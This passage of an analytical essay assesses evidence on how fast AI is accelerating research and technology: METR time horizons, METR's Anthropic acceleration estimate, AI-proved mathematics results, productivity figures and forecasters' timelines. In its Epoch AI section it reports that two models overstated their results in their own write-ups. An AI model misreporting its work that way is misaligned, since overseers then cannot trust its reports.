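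METR's figures for three models fit that finding. The time horizon grew from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. It then grew to five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. Progress was fast in both periods, but the doubling time got longer once models had passed the easy part of the scale. Three models are too few to confirm the finding, and the figure for the next one, Claude Opus 4.6, is evidence against it.

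In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative because METR had already estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's task set contained few tasks long enough to test the model properly. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

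METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four months and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. At that pace, task length grows eightfold a year. There is no sign yet of a slowdown, although an S-curve fitted to METR's earlier data implied that one had already begun.

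The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including the times for tasks that no human tester finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down but its slope, and so the doubling time, stays the same.

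The larger uncertainty is how much METR's tasks resemble other work. Most are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. For the November update, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A steady four-month doubling time on tasks with clear answers may therefore be a poor guide to AI progress on work that depends on judgment.

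### A faster pace at one company

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The new score was above the trend, but one score isn't enough to show that the trend has become steeper.

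METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a change inside one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

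Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the benchmarks understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the speed-up never happened. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

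Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but he allowed that the estimates could be wrong.

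The extrapolation depends on the speedup compounding. METR compared two periods and found that the second was faster, but a single jump to a new steady pace would produce the same result. In the long records of computing and economic growth, too, one jump fits about as well as a smooth acceleration. Only a third period, faster again than the second, would distinguish compounding from a single jump. Doubling the pace on well-specified tasks at one AI company is also far less than a tenfold increase across all of technology.

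### Mathematics in days

Mathematics has sped up more visibly than any other field. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's September solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of combined running time, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. A computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

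The amount of work those 88 hours replaced is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents sped up only the last part of a longer effort. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the breakdown also occurs without any outside force.

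Other results followed within weeks. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version existed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

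These results refute the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They also come from mathematics, the field best suited to rapid progress, because the work needs no laboratory and thousands of agents can try different approaches at once. In the earlier formula, the share of the work that AI does not speed up is close to zero, at least until people have to understand the answer.

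### Where the speed-up is unclear

AI research is a mixed case, because programmers can test code in seconds but a new training method may need long and expensive experiments. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and organisational investment.

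Six weeks later, in an interview that *The News International* reported on, the laboratory's leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. This differs in emphasis from the earlier statement, but both can be true. Moore's law held steady only because research effort kept growing, and AI could likewise be supplying the extra effort that a steady pace now requires. If so, progress would slow without AI, even though the curve shows no acceleration.

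Epoch AI tested research ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also in October 2026. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The test covers a single discovery, and models improve quickly, but it does show that writing most of a company's code is a different ability from coming up with new research ideas.

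The economy has changed even less. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. On Forethought's formula, a century of progress in a decade would mean productivity growing about 13% a year. The whole economy grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but *Axios* reported that this partly reflected investment in building AI. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

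Businesses have adopted AI gradually. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that, according to Census Bureau surveys, a quarter of American businesses used it, as did more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

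Amodei and Forethought both forecast what happens after AI reaches a level that the failed research test suggests it has not yet reached, so none of this refutes either forecast. The figures do count against the separate claim that rapid gains in AI already amount to rapid gains in technology or living standards.

### When people expect it

Forecasters disagree about when AI will reach the necessary level, and they often forecast different events.

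| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

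Earlier in the year, Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing this view, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. This is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it assumes that AI research resembles mathematics, and Epoch AI's test suggests that AI research is harder to speed up.

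Erdil, who had earlier judged explosive growth plausible but uncertain, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, about two years away, in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. He takes the possibility seriously, and much of his disagreement with Patel is about how long it takes to get from excellent AI researchers to machines that can do everything.

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The panel gave its dates assuming that the milestone arrives this century. It answered before the autumn's mathematical results, so its members might now choose earlier years. The milestone is also demanding, because AI that beat nine in ten professionals in every office occupation except one would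 not meet it.

Faster technological progress might not follow immediately either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers what would happen after machines could outperform people at every task. The median estimate was a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty, barely changed since 2016. If Patel is right about 2030 and Amodei about the following 5 to 10 years, the compressed century of biology would end between 2035 and 2040. Using the experts' median date instead of Patel's would move that to between 2055 and 2060.

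Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the right thing to forecast is when AI will gain new abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

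The figures for adoption and productivity support those who expect slower change, and so do METR's results on judgment. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, which can reorganise their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts. New firms built around AI might also replace slow ones, but they would still need customers, permits and, in medicine, patients.

Governments could also slow the pace deliberately. Forethought's prediction applies only if nobody agrees to slow AI down, and Amodei now wants rules to do that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such rules pass, a political decision will limit the value of intelligence, in addition to the factors he listed.

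Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future come mostly from different views of history and technological change, and much less from technical disagreements. That was truer in January 2025, when they wrote it. There is now data on several of the technical disagreements, including how long a task AI can finish and whether it can prove a famous theorem. The remaining dispute is largely about how a proof or a finished program affects the rest of life, and on that question the two sides do rely on different readings of history.

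### Solving problems and living through history

"A century in a decade" can mean that people get answers to a century's worth of problems in ten years, or that they live through a century's worth of change in that time. The results in mathematics are evidence for the first, but neither they nor METR's measurements show the second.

Forethought illustrates the second with a thought experiment that compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

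If every process sped up equally, including thought, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as it did but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so they have a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions. This is closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse predict, and it means that faster problem-solving would not produce a faster version of the last century. Many of that century's social changes happened because people grew up with a technology, argued about it and voted on it. The United States held 25 presidential elections in that period and would hold two or three in a decade.

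Mathematicians already face a small version of this problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. A computer can check a proof in a day, but people still need much longer to learn why it works, teach it and use it elsewhere. Engineers may still be able to use a result they don't understand, as doctors long did with many drugs, so some benefits could arrive well before the understanding.

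Amodei's boldest prediction shows how much the two kinds of compression can differ. He suggests that the human lifespan might double to 150 years, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, though he accepts that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths. If AI delivered the necessary drugs by 2040, researchers could see within a few years from falling death rates among the old that the drugs worked, and governments would have to rethink pensions almost at once. But a person who was 70 in 2040 would not turn 150 until 2120, and until then nobody would know how such a long life affects careers, marriages and families.
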